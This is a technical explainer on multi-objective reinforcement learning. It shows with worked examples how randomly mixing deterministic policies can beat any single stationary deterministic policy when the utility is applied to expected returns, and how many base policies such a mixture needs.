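# Mixture policies and time-varying deterministic policies when utility is applied to expected returns

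## Vector returns, utility of the average, and the kinds of policy

Multi-objective decision-making is the part of planning and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn to act from numerical rewards) that deals with several goals at once. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir operator who wants hydroelectric power, water for the farms downstream and a low risk of floods, where storing more water for the farms raises the risk of a flood. A multi-objective method scores each goal separately, and a utility function combines the scores into one number that expresses the user's preferences.

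When a user has several goals and cares about the average scores over many runs rather than the scores of each run, an agent can often do better by combining several simple policies, at random or in turn, than by following any one of them. Combining policies never helps when there is only one goal.

### A process with several rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each transition, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The multi-objective version changes only the reward, which becomes a vector with one component per objective.

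A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one run of the process under a policy. The vector return of an episode is the discounted sum of its reward vectors:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward vector at the first step, r₁ the one at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Transitions, and sometimes the agent's choices, are random, so G varies from episode to episode. The mean of G, written E[G], is the policy's expected return, which is also a vector with one average per objective.

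A small example illustrates most of what follows. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) adapted it from *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (White, 1982). There is one state with three actions, the agent acts forever, and nothing in the environment is random. Action a₁ gives a reward of (3,0), a₂ gives (0,3) and a₃ gives (1,1). At γ = 0.9, always taking a₁ gives a discounted return of (30,0), always taking a₂ gives (0,30), and always taking a₃ gives (10,10).

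Action a₃ gives less total reward than the other two, but it gives some reward in both objectives. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company with the same kind of choice. One site yields only the first mineral, another yields only the second, and a third yields both in smaller amounts. The owner may well prefer the third site, for instance to satisfy clients with different interests.

### Comparing one vector with another

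Any two policies can be ranked when their expected returns are single numbers, but not always when they are vectors. One policy Pareto-dominates another when its expected return is at least as high in every component and strictly higher in at least one. For example, (12,10) would dominate (10,10), but (30,0) does not because it is worse on the second objective. None of the three policies above dominates another. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy in the set being considered dominates it, so a policy that is Pareto optimal among simple policies can be dominated when more complex ones are included.

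Choosing between undominated policies requires the utility function u. Roijers and colleagues require only of u that more of one objective, with no less of any other, never makes the user worse off. If it always makes the user strictly better off, the best policy must be Pareto optimal. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for costs averaged over time, but the argument is general: a policy that dominated the best one would have strictly higher utility, a contradiction. Some natural utilities meet only the weaker condition. For example, the smaller of two components is 10 for both (10,10) and (30,10), so a dominated policy can tie for best, but it can never be the only best policy.

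### Averaging before or after the utility

There are two standard ways to combine a utility function with the randomness of episodes:

- Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[G]). Average the vector return first, then apply the utility.
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(G)]. Apply the utility to the return of each episode, then average the results.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, match each criterion to a kind of user. SER suits a company that processes large numbers of videos a day, because it cares about average power consumption, throughput and delay. ESR suits a patient, who goes through a course of treatment once and has no use for the average outcome over many patients. Hayes and colleagues show that either criterion can apply to the same activity. Commuting calls for SER if a relaxed employer lets early days make up for late ones, but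 for ESR if the commuter pays a fine for each late arrival.

The choice between SER and ESR can reverse a ranking. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, utility is the product of the two components of the return, and the agent makes one decision. The first option leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of (3,0) at every step or to one that gives (0,3). The second option always leads to a state that gives (1,1) at every step. Rewards start one step after the decision, so at γ = 0.9 the discounted return is nine times the per-step reward. The expected return is therefore (13.5, 13.5) for the first option and (9,9) for the second. Under SER, the first option has the higher utility, 182.25 against 81. Under ESR, its utility is 0, because one component of the return is zero in every episode, while the second option still has a utility of 81. The randomness here comes from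 the environment, but the same problem arises when an agent randomises over its own behaviour.

Researchers long paid little attention to the second criterion, ESR. Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on multi-objective Markov decision processes that used it, although they thought it suited many real problems better, including medical treatment.

A third possibility is to apply the utility to each step's reward and add up the results. Mertens and colleagues illustrate all three options with workers who handle toxic substances. Harm from years of low exposure depends on the long-run average dose, so SER fits. When harm depends on the total dose over a month, ESR fits, with the month as the episode. A single heavy dose does its damage on the day, so the utility should apply to each step. They argue that a responsible employer has to consider all three at once, but that existing methods require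 choosing one.

### Concave utilities

A utility function is concave when the utility of a blend is never lower than the same blend of the utilities. In symbols, for any two vectors x and y and any p between 0 and 1,

u(px + (1 − p)y) ≥ p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y).

If u is concave, u(E[G]) is at least E[u(G)] for every policy, so the SER score is never below the ESR score. A weighted sum of the components always satisfies the concavity condition with equality. Three other examples cover most of the preferences that matter for combining policies.

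If utility is the minimum of the components, it equals the return on the worst-served objective. The vectors (8,2) and (2,8) each have utility 2, while their average, (5,5), has utility 5. The same function appears in planning under model uncertainty. If each component is the return under one possible model of the world, the minimum is the worst-case return, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats it this way.

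With the utility ln x₁ + ln x₂, doubling either component adds the same amount of utility whatever its level, so an extra unit adds more utility when it goes to the smaller component. A component of zero gives a utility of minus infinity, which rules out any policy whose expected return is zero in either objective. When both components are positive, this utility ranks expected return vectors in the same order as the product x₁x₂.

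The last example is to maximise the second objective, provided the first reaches a floor. With the floor at 5, the return (10,10) scores 10 and (30,0) scores 0, while (0,30) fails the condition. Whether this utility is concave depends on the score for failing. If that score is minus infinity, the utility is concave. When either vector misses the floor, the right-hand side of the inequality is minus infinity, so the inequality holds. When both reach it, so does every blend of them, and the second component of the blend is the blend of the second components, so the two sides are equal. A score of minus infinity fits the usual understanding of a constraint, which Roijers and colleagues describe as making any policy that breaks it inferior to any policy that meets it.

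*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes a softer threshold, where utility is a fixed amount at or above the required level and zero below it. This function is not concave, so results that rely on concavity do not cover it. For example, with a threshold of 5 and a fixed amount of 1, the returns 0 and 8 have an average utility of one half, but their midpoint, 4, has a utility of zero.

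Concave utilities are common because users often want a balance between objectives. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends them as a natural way to encode fairness or risk aversion, and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its notion of fairness on a concave welfare function of the objectives.

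### The kinds of policy

Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, classify policies in two ways. A Markov policy uses only the current state, though its rule may change from one step to the next, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Either kind may be deterministic or randomised.

A finer division is more useful for combining policies. It distinguishes policies by how often the agent randomizes and by which part of the history it uses, such as the number of steps taken or the accrued reward, which is the vector of (discounted) rewards received so far in the episode. The base policies in the table are the deterministic policies that the agent combines, here "always a₁" and "always a₂".

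| Kind of policy | What the action depends on | Where chance enters | An instance with the three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary deterministic | State | Nowhere | Always a₁ |
| Nonstationary deterministic | State and time step | Nowhere | a₁ and a₂ in alternation |
| Switching on accrued reward | State and accrued reward, sometimes also time | Nowhere | a₂ if the first component is ahead so far, otherwise a₁ |
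| Mixture | State, and the base policy drawn at the start | Once per episode | Toss a coin, then always a₁ or always a₂ |
| Stationary stochastic | State | Every step | Toss a coin before each action |

The column on chance covers only the agent's own random draws, since the environment may be random in every row. Authors use "non-stationary" differently, and Hayes and colleagues apply it to any policy that conditions on something besides the current state, including accrued reward. Time and accrued reward are worth distinguishing, however, because only accrued reward reflects the agent's luck so far in the episode.

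Whether a policy has memory depends partly on how the state is defined. Mertens and colleagues point out that one can always include the memory in the state. If the state includes the step count and the accrued reward, policies of the second and third kinds become stationary. This makes the set of states much larger, and Roijers and colleagues warn that it can grow until the problem is intractable.

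### Why one objective needs only the simplest kind

In a process with finitely many states and actions, a single objective and discounted rewards, some stationary deterministic policy is always among the best. Let V(s) stand for the highest expected return that any policy can obtain from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward for action a and s′ is the next state. An agent that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal, and its choice depends on the state alone.

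The extra features in the table gain nothing here. The process never ends, so the future from a given state looks the same at step 5 as at step 500, and knowing the time step doesn't help. The accrued reward adds the same amount to the total of every option, so it doesn't change which one is best. Randomising doesn't help either because, as Feinstein and colleagues note, the value of a randomised action is a weighted average of the values of the actions it draws from, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

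All of this survives a linear utility. Let w be a vector of weights, so that u(G) = w·G, the weighted sum of the components. Multiplication by w distributes over the sum of rewards, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Roijers and colleagues therefore obtain

w·E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[w·r₀ + γ(w·r₁) + γ²(w·r₂) + …].

The right-hand side is the expected return of a single-objective process with the same states, actions and probabilities, whose reward at each step is w·r. A stationary deterministic policy is optimal for that process, so it is also optimal for the original problem. SER and ESR coincide for linear utilities because w·E[G] = E[w·G].

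With weights w and 1 − w, the three actions in the example have weighted rewards of 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1. The larger of the first two is at least 1.5 for any w, so the best policy always takes a₁ or always takes a₂, and a₃ is never optimal under a linear utility. A weighted sum therefore cannot represent the preference of a user who likes (10,10) better than both (30,0) and (0,30).

The minimum does express it, but the argument for simple policies then fails at its first step. Without discounting, an agent that takes a₁ once and a₂ once has accrued (3,3), whose minimum is 3, but the minimum of each separate reward is 0, and these sum to 0. Utility therefore no longer adds up step by step. The accrued reward also can no longer be ignored as a constant, because an agent with (3,0) has reason to take a₂ next and an agent with (0,3) has reason to take a₁.

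Under SER with the minimum as utility, always taking a₁ or always taking a₂ scores 0, and always taking a₃ scores 10. No stationary deterministic policy in this example scores higher than 10, but some policies of each of the other four kinds do.

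## Why combining policies can beat the best single one

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before the episode starts, then takes a₁ at every step if it lands heads and a₂ at every step if it lands tails. At γ = 0.9, the return is (30,0) or (0,30) with equal probability, so the expected return is (15,15). Under SER with the minimum as utility, this mixture policy scores 15, while the best stationary deterministic policy scores 10.

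### A draw between policies averages their returns

The same arithmetic works for any two policies. If a mixture policy draws π with probability p and π′ otherwise, each episode is an ordinary episode of one or the other. Therefore

E[G] = p·E[G | π] + (1 − p)·E[G | π′].

As p goes from 0 to 1, the expected return moves in a straight line from that of π′ to that of π. This holds regardless of discounting or how the environment behaves, even if the base policies are random or have memory.

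The attainable set contains every expected vector return that a policy can produce. By the equation above, it also contains the line segment between any two of its points, so it is convex. In the three-action example, the stationary deterministic policies produce only three points. Choosing among these policies at random, with different probabilities, can produce any point in the triangle with corners (30,0), (0,30) and (10,10).

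Roijers and colleagues give the formula for the example at any discount factor. Drawing "always a₁" with probability p and "always a₂" otherwise yields

(3p/(1 − γ), 3(1 − p)/(1 − γ)).

Always taking a₃ yields 1/(1 − γ) in each component. An even draw yields 1.5/(1 − γ) in each, which is 50 per cent more for any γ. Every p from one third to two thirds gives a return that dominates that of a₃. For instance, the return is (10, 20) at γ = 0.9 and p = 1/3.

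No policy can dominate a mixture of "always a₁" and "always a₂". Each action gives a total reward of at most 3 across the two objectives, so at γ = 0.9 the components of any policy's expected return add up to at most 30. Every such mixture reaches exactly 30.

### Why no policy does better than a mixture

Roijers and colleagues prove that mixtures always reach the upper edge of the attainable set, even in larger problems where that edge is harder to see. Their proof uses a convex coverage set, a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every linear weighting of the objectives. For each weighting, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, so the set can consist of such policies alone. It is then finite if there are finitely many states and actions. In the example it contains "always a₁" and "always a₂".

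Let B be the set of all vectors equal to or dominated by the expected return of some mixture of these policies, and suppose some policy has an expected return q outside B.

1. B is convex, so a flat surface separates q from it. In other words, there are weights w for which w·q is greater than w·x for every x in B.
2. None of these weights is negative. B extends downwards without limit in every component, so a negative weight would make w·x as large as one likes. If a weight is zero, one can raise it slightly without upsetting the inequality, because there are only finitely many base policies to check.
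3. The weights w therefore define an ordinary linear utility, and the convex coverage set contains a policy that is optimal for it. The return of that policy scores at least w·q, but it lies in B, which contradicts step 1.

So for every policy, some mixture has a return that equals or dominates that policy's return. No mixture can dominate a Pareto optimal policy, so some mixture must equal its return.

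A planner that allows mixtures can therefore discard "always a₃", even though it is Pareto optimal among stationary deterministic policies. Roijers and colleagues note that people usually treat the full set of Pareto-optimal policies as the solution to a multi-objective problem. In their classification, that set is required only when the user wants several policies to choose from, the utility may be nonlinear, and all the policies must be deterministic. Otherwise a convex coverage set is enough.

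Some mixtures of policies from the set are dominated. If the example had a fourth action that gave (2,2), always taking it would return (20,20), and the convex coverage set would have three members. An even draw between "always a₁" and "always a₂" would still return (15,15), which (20,20) dominates. Roijers and colleagues note that one should mix only policies that are neighbours on the upper surface. An even draw between "always a₁" and the new policy would return (25,10), which no policy dominates.

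Roijers and colleagues also cite a different proof by Wakuta (1999), which uses stationary policies that randomise at every step instead of drawing one policy at the start.

### When a mixture gains and when it does not

Under SER, a mixture can beat the best stationary deterministic policy exactly when some expected return in the attainable set has higher utility than that policy. Whether such a return exists depends on the shape of the utility function and on the returns available.

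A convex utility reverses the inequality for concave utilities, so the utility of a mixture is at most the weighted average of its base policies' utilities. That average cannot exceed the largest of those utilities, so some base policy does at least as well as the mixture. A linear utility is a borderline case in which a mixture can tie with all its base policies, but only if they tie with each other.

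The table gives the utility of the four policies at γ = 0.9 under one linear, one convex and two concave utility functions. The function in the last column adds 1 to each component before taking logarithms, so the utility stays finite when a component is zero.

| Policy | Expected return | Mean of the components (linear) | Larger component (convex) | Smaller component (concave) | ln(1 + x₁) + ln(1 + x₂) (concave) |
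|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | (30,0) | 15 | 30 | 0 | 3.43 |
| Always a₂ | (0,30) | 15 | 30 | 0 | 3.43 |
| Always a₃ | (10,10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.80 |
| Even draw between a₁ and a₂ | (15,15) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5.55 |

An even draw is the best mixture under both concave utilities. Under the minimum, a draw with probability p scores the smaller of 30p and 30(1 − p), which is largest when the two are equal, at p = 1/2. The sum of logarithms equals the logarithm of (1 + 30p)(31 − 30p). These two factors add to 32, so their product is largest when both are 16, which is also at p = 1/2.

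The best mixture can beat a policy without dominating it. If the user gives the first logarithm double weight, the best probability for a₁ rises to about 0.68 and the expected return is about (20.3, 9.7). This is slightly worse than a₃ on the second objective, but its utility is 8.49, compared with 7.19 for a₃. The constraint from the previous section, which requires at least 5 on the first objective, also favours an uneven mixture. Taking a₁ with probability one sixth gives an expected return of (5, 25), which scores 25, compared with 10 for a₃.

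A concave utility does not guarantee that combining policies beats the best single one. With the fourth action available, (20,20) has the highest minimum of any attainable return vector, and a single deterministic policy reaches it. Combining policies also gives no gain when the user's preference for one objective is strong enough. If the user weights the first logarithm by 31 or more, always taking a₁ is optimal, although the utility is still concave.

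Suppose the utility function u is smooth and concave. Let x be the return of the best stationary deterministic policy, and let w be the gradient of u at x, which is the rate at which utility rises with each component of the return. A mixture can beat this policy exactly when some other base policy has a return y with w·y greater than w·x. Giving such a policy a small probability raises utility. If no such policy exists, concavity rules out a gain, because a mixture with return z has utility at most u(x) + w·(z − x), and w·(z − x) is not positive.

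In the original example with equal weights, the best stationary deterministic policy returns (10,10), where each logarithm rises at a rate of 1/11. When these rates are used to weight the returns, (30,0) scores 30/11 and (10,10) scores 20/11, so mixing helps. If the first logarithm is instead given 31 times the weight of the second, both weighted logarithms rise at a rate of 1 at (30,0). The three returns then score 30, 30 and 20. None scores higher than (30,0), so mixing does not help.

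Combining policies can also help when the utility function is not concave. For example, a utility of 1 when both components of the expected return are at least 12, and 0 otherwise, is neither concave nor convex. Under this utility, all three deterministic policies score 0 and the even draw scores 1.

None of these gains carries over to ESR, where a mixture's score is p times the score of one base policy plus (1 − p) times the score of the other. This weighted average cannot exceed the better of the two scores, whatever the utility function.

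### How many policies the agent needs to mix

Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove that an agent can exactly match the expected return of any policy by drawing one of at most d + 1 deterministic policies at the start of the episode, where d is the number of objectives. This holds even when the policy being matched randomizes at every step and can produce infinitely many different sequences of actions. The deterministic policies may use the whole history, and every objective must have a finite expected value under every policy. The objectives can be almost any numerical measure of a whole episode, such as a discounted sum or whether the agent ever reaches a goal.

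The first step of the proof is that an agent could draw all its random numbers at the start of the episode and then act deterministically. The expected return of any randomised policy is therefore an average of the expected returns of deterministic policies, possibly infinitely many of them.

Replacing this with a finite average is hardest when the target return lies on the boundary of the attainable set. Main and Randour then choose a linear weighting under which no attainable point scores higher than the target, and keep only the points that tie with it. They repeat this within the resulting lower-dimensional set until the target is no longer on its boundary. They then show that the returns of deterministic policies in that set surround the target closely enough for a finite average of them to equal it.

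The number d + 1 comes from Carathéodory's theorem. In d dimensions, if a point is a weighted average of a set of points, it is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. With two objectives the returns lie in a plane, and any polygon can be cut into triangles without adding corners, so three points are enough. In the three-action example, the agent can produce (12,12) by drawing a₃ with probability 0.6 and a₁ and a₂ with probability 0.2 each. No mixture of only two of these base policies can produce it, because it lies inside the triangle formed by the three returns, not on an edge.

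But a user who wants more of both objectives has no reason to choose (12,12) when (15,15) is available, and (15,15) needs only two policies. The same saving is possible in general. If we raise every component of a finite mixture's return by the same amount, the point eventually reaches the boundary of the region that the base policies span. This boundary consists of flat faces with at most d − 1 dimensions, so by Carathéodory's theorem, mixing d policies is enough to reach any point on it. Main and Randour conclude that d policies are always enough to match or improve on a given expected return in every objective.

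In some cases d, the number of objectives, is also the minimum number of base policies the mixture needs. Suppose there are three objectives and three actions, with rewards (3,0,0), (0,3,0) and (0,0,3), and each base policy always takes a different one of these actions. Choosing among the three policies with equal probability gives an expected return of 10 in each objective at γ = 0.9, but mixing only two of them leaves one objective at zero.

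### The train or the bicycle

Main and Randour illustrate the need for mixing with a commuter who can take the train or ride a bicycle during a rail strike. The commuter wants a high probability of arriving on time and a low average journey time. The train is usually delayed, but the commuter can go back and try again or switch to the bicycle. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes the same dilemma with a 40-minute deadline.

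In Main and Randour's version, no deterministic policy gives the commuter both a more than 90 per cent chance of arriving on time and an average journey time under 27 minutes. The commuter can meet both conditions by choosing at random between a policy that always waits for the train and one that tries the train twice and then takes the bicycle.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each attempt to catch a train succeeds with probability one third. A successful attempt brings the commuter to work in 16 minutes, and a failed one takes 5 minutes. The bicycle always takes 30 minutes.

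| Policy | Probability of arriving within 40 minutes | Average journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle at once | 100% | 30.0 |
| Try the train once, then bicycle | 100% | 28.7 |
| Try the train twice, then bicycle | 100% | 27.8 |
| Always the train | 86.8% | 26.0 |
| Even draw between the last two | 93.4% | 26.9 |

After two failed attempts at the train, a commuter has used 10 minutes and can still arrive by bicycle exactly at the deadline. After three failures the bicycle is too late, so policies that try the train three or more times before cycling are on time at most 86.8 per cent of the time. Only the first three deterministic policies in the table are therefore on time more than 90 per cent of the time, and all three take longer than 27 minutes on average. The even draw satisfies both conditions with two policies, which are enough for two objectives.

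The policy of trying twice needs memory, because the commuter returns home after each failed attempt and has to remember how many attempts have failed.

### When stationary base policies are not enough

The proof by Roijers and colleagues assumes that all objectives share one discount factor. If the discount factors differ, a weighted sum of the objectives no longer reduces to a standard discounted problem, and the best base policies may need memory. Main and Randour give an example in a deterministic environment. The agent earns 1 per step on the second objective until it decides to move on, and 1 per step on the first objective from then on, plus a fixed 1 on the first objective. The discount factor is 3/4 for the first objective and 1/2 for the second.

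A stationary policy can move on after one step, which returns (4, 1), or never move on, which returns (1, 2). Moving on after two steps returns (3.25, 1.5), but the policy has to count steps. Choosing randomly between the two stationary policies, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, gives an expected return of (3.25, 1.25), which is worse on the second objective. Each later time for moving on adds another corner to the attainable set, so there are infinitely many corners, all Pareto optimal. A mixture of two base policies can still reach any Pareto-optimal return, but those policies may have to count arbitrarily high.

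### What fails without finite expectations

With finitely many states and actions, discounted returns have finite expectations, but undiscounted totals may not. Main and Randour give an undiscounted example in which no finite mixture is enough. At each step, the agent either stays and earns a reward of 1, or moves to a goal state and earns nothing more. The first objective is the probability of ever reaching the goal, and the second is the expected total reward. Staying for n steps and then leaving gives (1,n), and staying forever gives (0,∞).

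A randomised policy can achieve (1,∞) by staying for 1 step with probability 1/2, 2 steps with probability 1/4, 4 steps with probability 1/8, and so on, doubling the stay and halving the probability each time. The agent eventually leaves with probability 1. Each of the infinitely many possible lengths of stay adds 1/2 to the expected total reward, so the total is infinite.

A finite mixture cannot do this. If it gives any probability to staying forever, the first objective is below 1, and if it gives none, the second is finite. Main and Randour prove that finite mixtures can still approximate the result, provided each objective has a well-defined expected value, which may be infinite. Here a single deterministic policy is enough. Staying for a million steps and then leaving gives (1, 1,000,000), and staying longer raises the second value without limit.

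## Drawing one policy at random for each episode

To build a mixture policy, a designer finds a set of base policies and keeps those whose expected returns lie on the upper surface of the attainable set. The designer then looks for the draw probabilities that give the averaged return the highest utility. The agent then only has to draw one policy per episode.

### Space Traders

In *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) devised a problem small enough to work through by hand. A ship leaves planet A with a shipment for planet B and must return with the payment. On each leg the agent chooses one of three routes. The indirect route is slow but safe, pirates sometimes stop ships on the direct route, and the teleporter takes no time but fails more often. A failure ends the episode.

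| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 100% | 12 | – |
| A to B | Direct | 90% | 6 | 1 |
| A to B | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 100% | 10 | – |
| B to A | Direct | 90% | 8 | 7 |
| B to A | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The first objective is 1 if the ship gets home and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of success. The second is the negative of the time taken, so higher values are better. There is no discounting.

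A deterministic policy fixes one route for each leg, so there are nine policies. Each is named by two letters, so DI takes the direct route out and the indirect route home. Its first leg takes 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 units of time on average. The second leg takes 10 but happens only if the first succeeds, so it adds 9 on average. The expected return of DI is therefore (0.9, −14.5).

| Policy | Expected return | Position |
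|---|---|---|
| II | (1, −22) | On the upper surface |
| DI | (0.9, −14.5) | Undominated, but below the surface |
| ID | (0.9, −19.9) | Dominated by DI |
| TI | (0.85, −8.5) | On the upper surface |
| IT | (0.85, −12) | Dominated by TI |
| DD | (0.81, −12.61) | Dominated by TI |
| DT | (0.765, −5.5) | Undominated, but below the surface |
| TD | (0.765, −6.715) | Dominated by DT |
| TT | (0.7225, 0) | On the upper surface |

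The user wants the shortest average time with a success probability of at least 0.88. Only II, DI and ID meet that requirement, and DI has the shortest average time of the three.

Vamplew and colleagues designed the problem to expose a fault in a common family of learning methods, which estimate a vector of future returns for each action in each state and then pick the action whose vector best suits the user. At planet B, the direct route home succeeds with probability 0.9, which clears the floor, and it is faster than the indirect route, so the agent takes it. With that return leg, starting from planet A by the direct route would bring the overall success probability down to 0.81, and starting by teleport would bring it down to 0.765. Both are below the floor, so the agent has to start by the indirect route. It ends up with ID, which is as safe as DI but takes 5.4 units longer. In *An empirical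 investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues explore changes to the reward and to the learning algorithm as remedies.

A designer who accepts mixtures can find the base policies with linear weightings alone. Under a linear weighting, the agent can safely choose the best action in each state separately.

### Finding the base policies

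If the designer scores a policy as a weight times its probability of success, minus its average time, then for any fixed weight this is an ordinary problem with one objective.

With two objectives, a short search over the weight on success finds every base policy that the designer needs. It starts with the best policy for each objective alone, here II for success and TT for time. These two tie at a weight of 22/0.2775, or about 79.3, where both score 57.3. The best policy at that weight is TI, which scores 58.9. The search then repeats the step for each new pair of neighbours. II and TI tie at a weight of 90, and TI and TT at about 66.7. No other policy scores higher at either weight, so the search ends with II, TI and TT. The search always stops because each solution either adds a corner to the surface or confirms an edge, and there are finitely many deterministic policies.

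DI never appears because it is not the best policy at any price. At a price of 90, for example, it scores 66.5, while II and TI each score 68.

With more objectives, the edges become faces and the search is harder to organise. Roijers and colleagues survey several alternatives, the simplest of which is to run a learning method repeatedly with different weights. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) reduced the computation this takes by starting each run from the policy learned for the most similar weights. Barrett and Narayanan (2008) instead store, for every state and action, all the value vectors that are best under some weighting. They update these sets together, so a single run covers every weighting.

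Roijers and colleagues also describe a 2009 method by Vamplew and three co-authors for episodic tasks. The agent first learns policies that are optimal for a range of linear weightings, and the method then combines them into a mixture that is optimal for a nonlinear utility. Shelton's 2001 method starts with the best policy for each individual objective and draws one of them per episode. It improves this mixture by hill-climbing, where each step follows a weighted combination of the objectives' gradients. The weights only set the direction of the step, and the method never applies a utility function to the returns.

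### Choosing the probabilities

If the utility function is concave, finding the draw probabilities is the easy part, because any set of probabilities that no small change can improve is the best set overall.

Vamplew and colleagues draw TI with probability 0.65 and II with probability 0.35. The expected return is (0.9025, −13.225), which beats DI on both objectives. The mixture dominates DI for any probability of II between one third and four ninths.

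The user has no use for a success probability above 0.88, however, so the designer can draw II less often. Drawing TI with probability 0.8 and II with probability 0.2 gives an expected return of (0.88, −11.2), which is exactly at the floor. This saves 3.3 units of time compared with DI, or about 23 per cent. Vamplew and colleagues describe the floor in words as "at least" 0.88, but their formula requires more than 0.88. Under the formula, the 80/20 mixture just fails, and the designer would have to draw II with probability slightly above 0.2. No mixture would then be best, because the designer could always bring the average time closer to 11.2 by moving that probability closer to 0.2.

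No policy of any kind can meet the floor with a lower average time. If a policy's score is 90 times its success probability minus its average time, no policy scores above 68. A success probability of 0.88 contributes 79.2 to the score, so the average time must be at least 11.2.

The same calculation shows how much is lost by mixing policies that are not neighbours on the surface. With a weight of 90, TT scores only 65, so any mixture that sometimes draws TT scores below 68 and falls below the edge between TI and II. For instance, a mixture of II and TT has to draw II about 57 per cent of the time to reach the floor, and it takes 12.5 units of time on average. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) similarly proves, for control problems with a constraint on a probability, that a mixture that is optimal for some weight has zero probability of drawing a policy that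 isn't itself optimal for that weight. Policies are neighbours when they are all optimal for the same weight, and with three objectives there may be three of them, at the corners of one triangular face.

The 80/20 mixture follows TI, which fails 15 per cent of the time, in four episodes out of five. In the rest it follows II, which never fails but takes 22 units of time. Vamplew and colleagues argue that policies that vary this widely may not suit every context, and that many users would prefer the more consistent outcome of a deterministic policy. Methods for finding policies like DI therefore remain useful.

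### A lottery or a rota

When the agent draws a policy at random for each episode, it may use one base policy more often than the designer intended. If the designer knows there will be many episodes, they can avoid this by fixing the order of the policies in advance.

If the agent draws "always a₁" or "always a₂" with equal probability for each episode at γ = 0.9, the return in each objective is either 30 or 0, with a standard deviation of 15. Over 100 episodes, the average return has a standard deviation of 15/√100 = 1.5. In about 2 per cent of such runs, the agent draws a₁ fewer than 40 times, which leaves the first objective's average below 12. Alternating the two policies gives an average of exactly (15,15) after 100 episodes.

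If the user applies the minimum to the average over those 100 episodes, the rota scores 15. The lottery scores about 13.8 on average, because its score is the average for whichever objective the random draws favoured less.

Suppose the agent should follow one policy in a share p of N episodes and another policy in the rest. If it draws the policy at random for each episode, the actual share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). A fixed schedule can keep the count of each policy within half an episode of its target, so the share is off by at most 1/(2N). The resulting error in the average return is the error in the share multiplied by the difference between the two policies' expected returns. Making this error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many episodes with random draws and ten times as many with a fixed schedule.

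The faster rate applies only to the error that comes from the draw. In Space Traders, the results of a rota of four TI episodes followed by one II episode still depend on whether the teleporter fails. Over 100 episodes, the standard deviation of the average time is about 0.63 units with the 80/20 lottery and 0.32 with the rota. The standard deviation of the success rate is almost the same for both, 3.25 and 3.19 percentage points, because nearly all the variation comes from teleporter failures. When the environment is random, the total error of a rota therefore still shrinks only at the rate 1/√N.

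A lottery also needs no memory from one episode to the next, and many copies of an agent can run it without coordinating. A rota needs a shared counter, and it can synchronize with a cycle in the environment. If the ship makes one trip per working day, the five-episode rota sends it by the slow, safe route every Friday, and the average will be skewed if Friday's trips differ from the others. Shuffling the order within each block of five avoids this and keeps the counts exact.

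### Mixtures of the policies met in training

Some learning algorithms produce a mixture without a separate search for base policies. They solve a series of linear problems, changing the weights each time, and return an even mixture of all the policies they found.

The Frank–Wolfe method is the most direct example. In each round, it computes the gradient of the utility function at the current mixture's expected return, finds the best policy using that gradient as the weights on the returns, and adds that policy to the mixture. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) uses a method of this kind to plan exploration and credits it to Hazan and others (2019) and Zahavy and others (2021).

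In the three-action example with utility ln(1 + x₁) + ln(1 + x₂), suppose the method starts with "always a₁". At (30,0), an extra unit of the second objective is worth 31 times as much as an extra unit of the first, so the next policy is "always a₂". The average of the two policies returns (15,15), where both actions are equally good. If the method then adds "always a₁", the average moves to (20,10), and adding "always a₂" in the next round brings it back to (15,15). After k rounds, the average is within 15/k of (15,15) in each objective. The latest policy still returns zero in one objective, so it is no better than the first.

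Apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a given reward, can also produce a mixture policy. The agent tries to match the expert's average score on a set of measurements. If that average is (15,15), an agent that randomly picks a₁ or a₂ for each whole episode can match it exactly, even though none of its individual episodes looks like the expert's.

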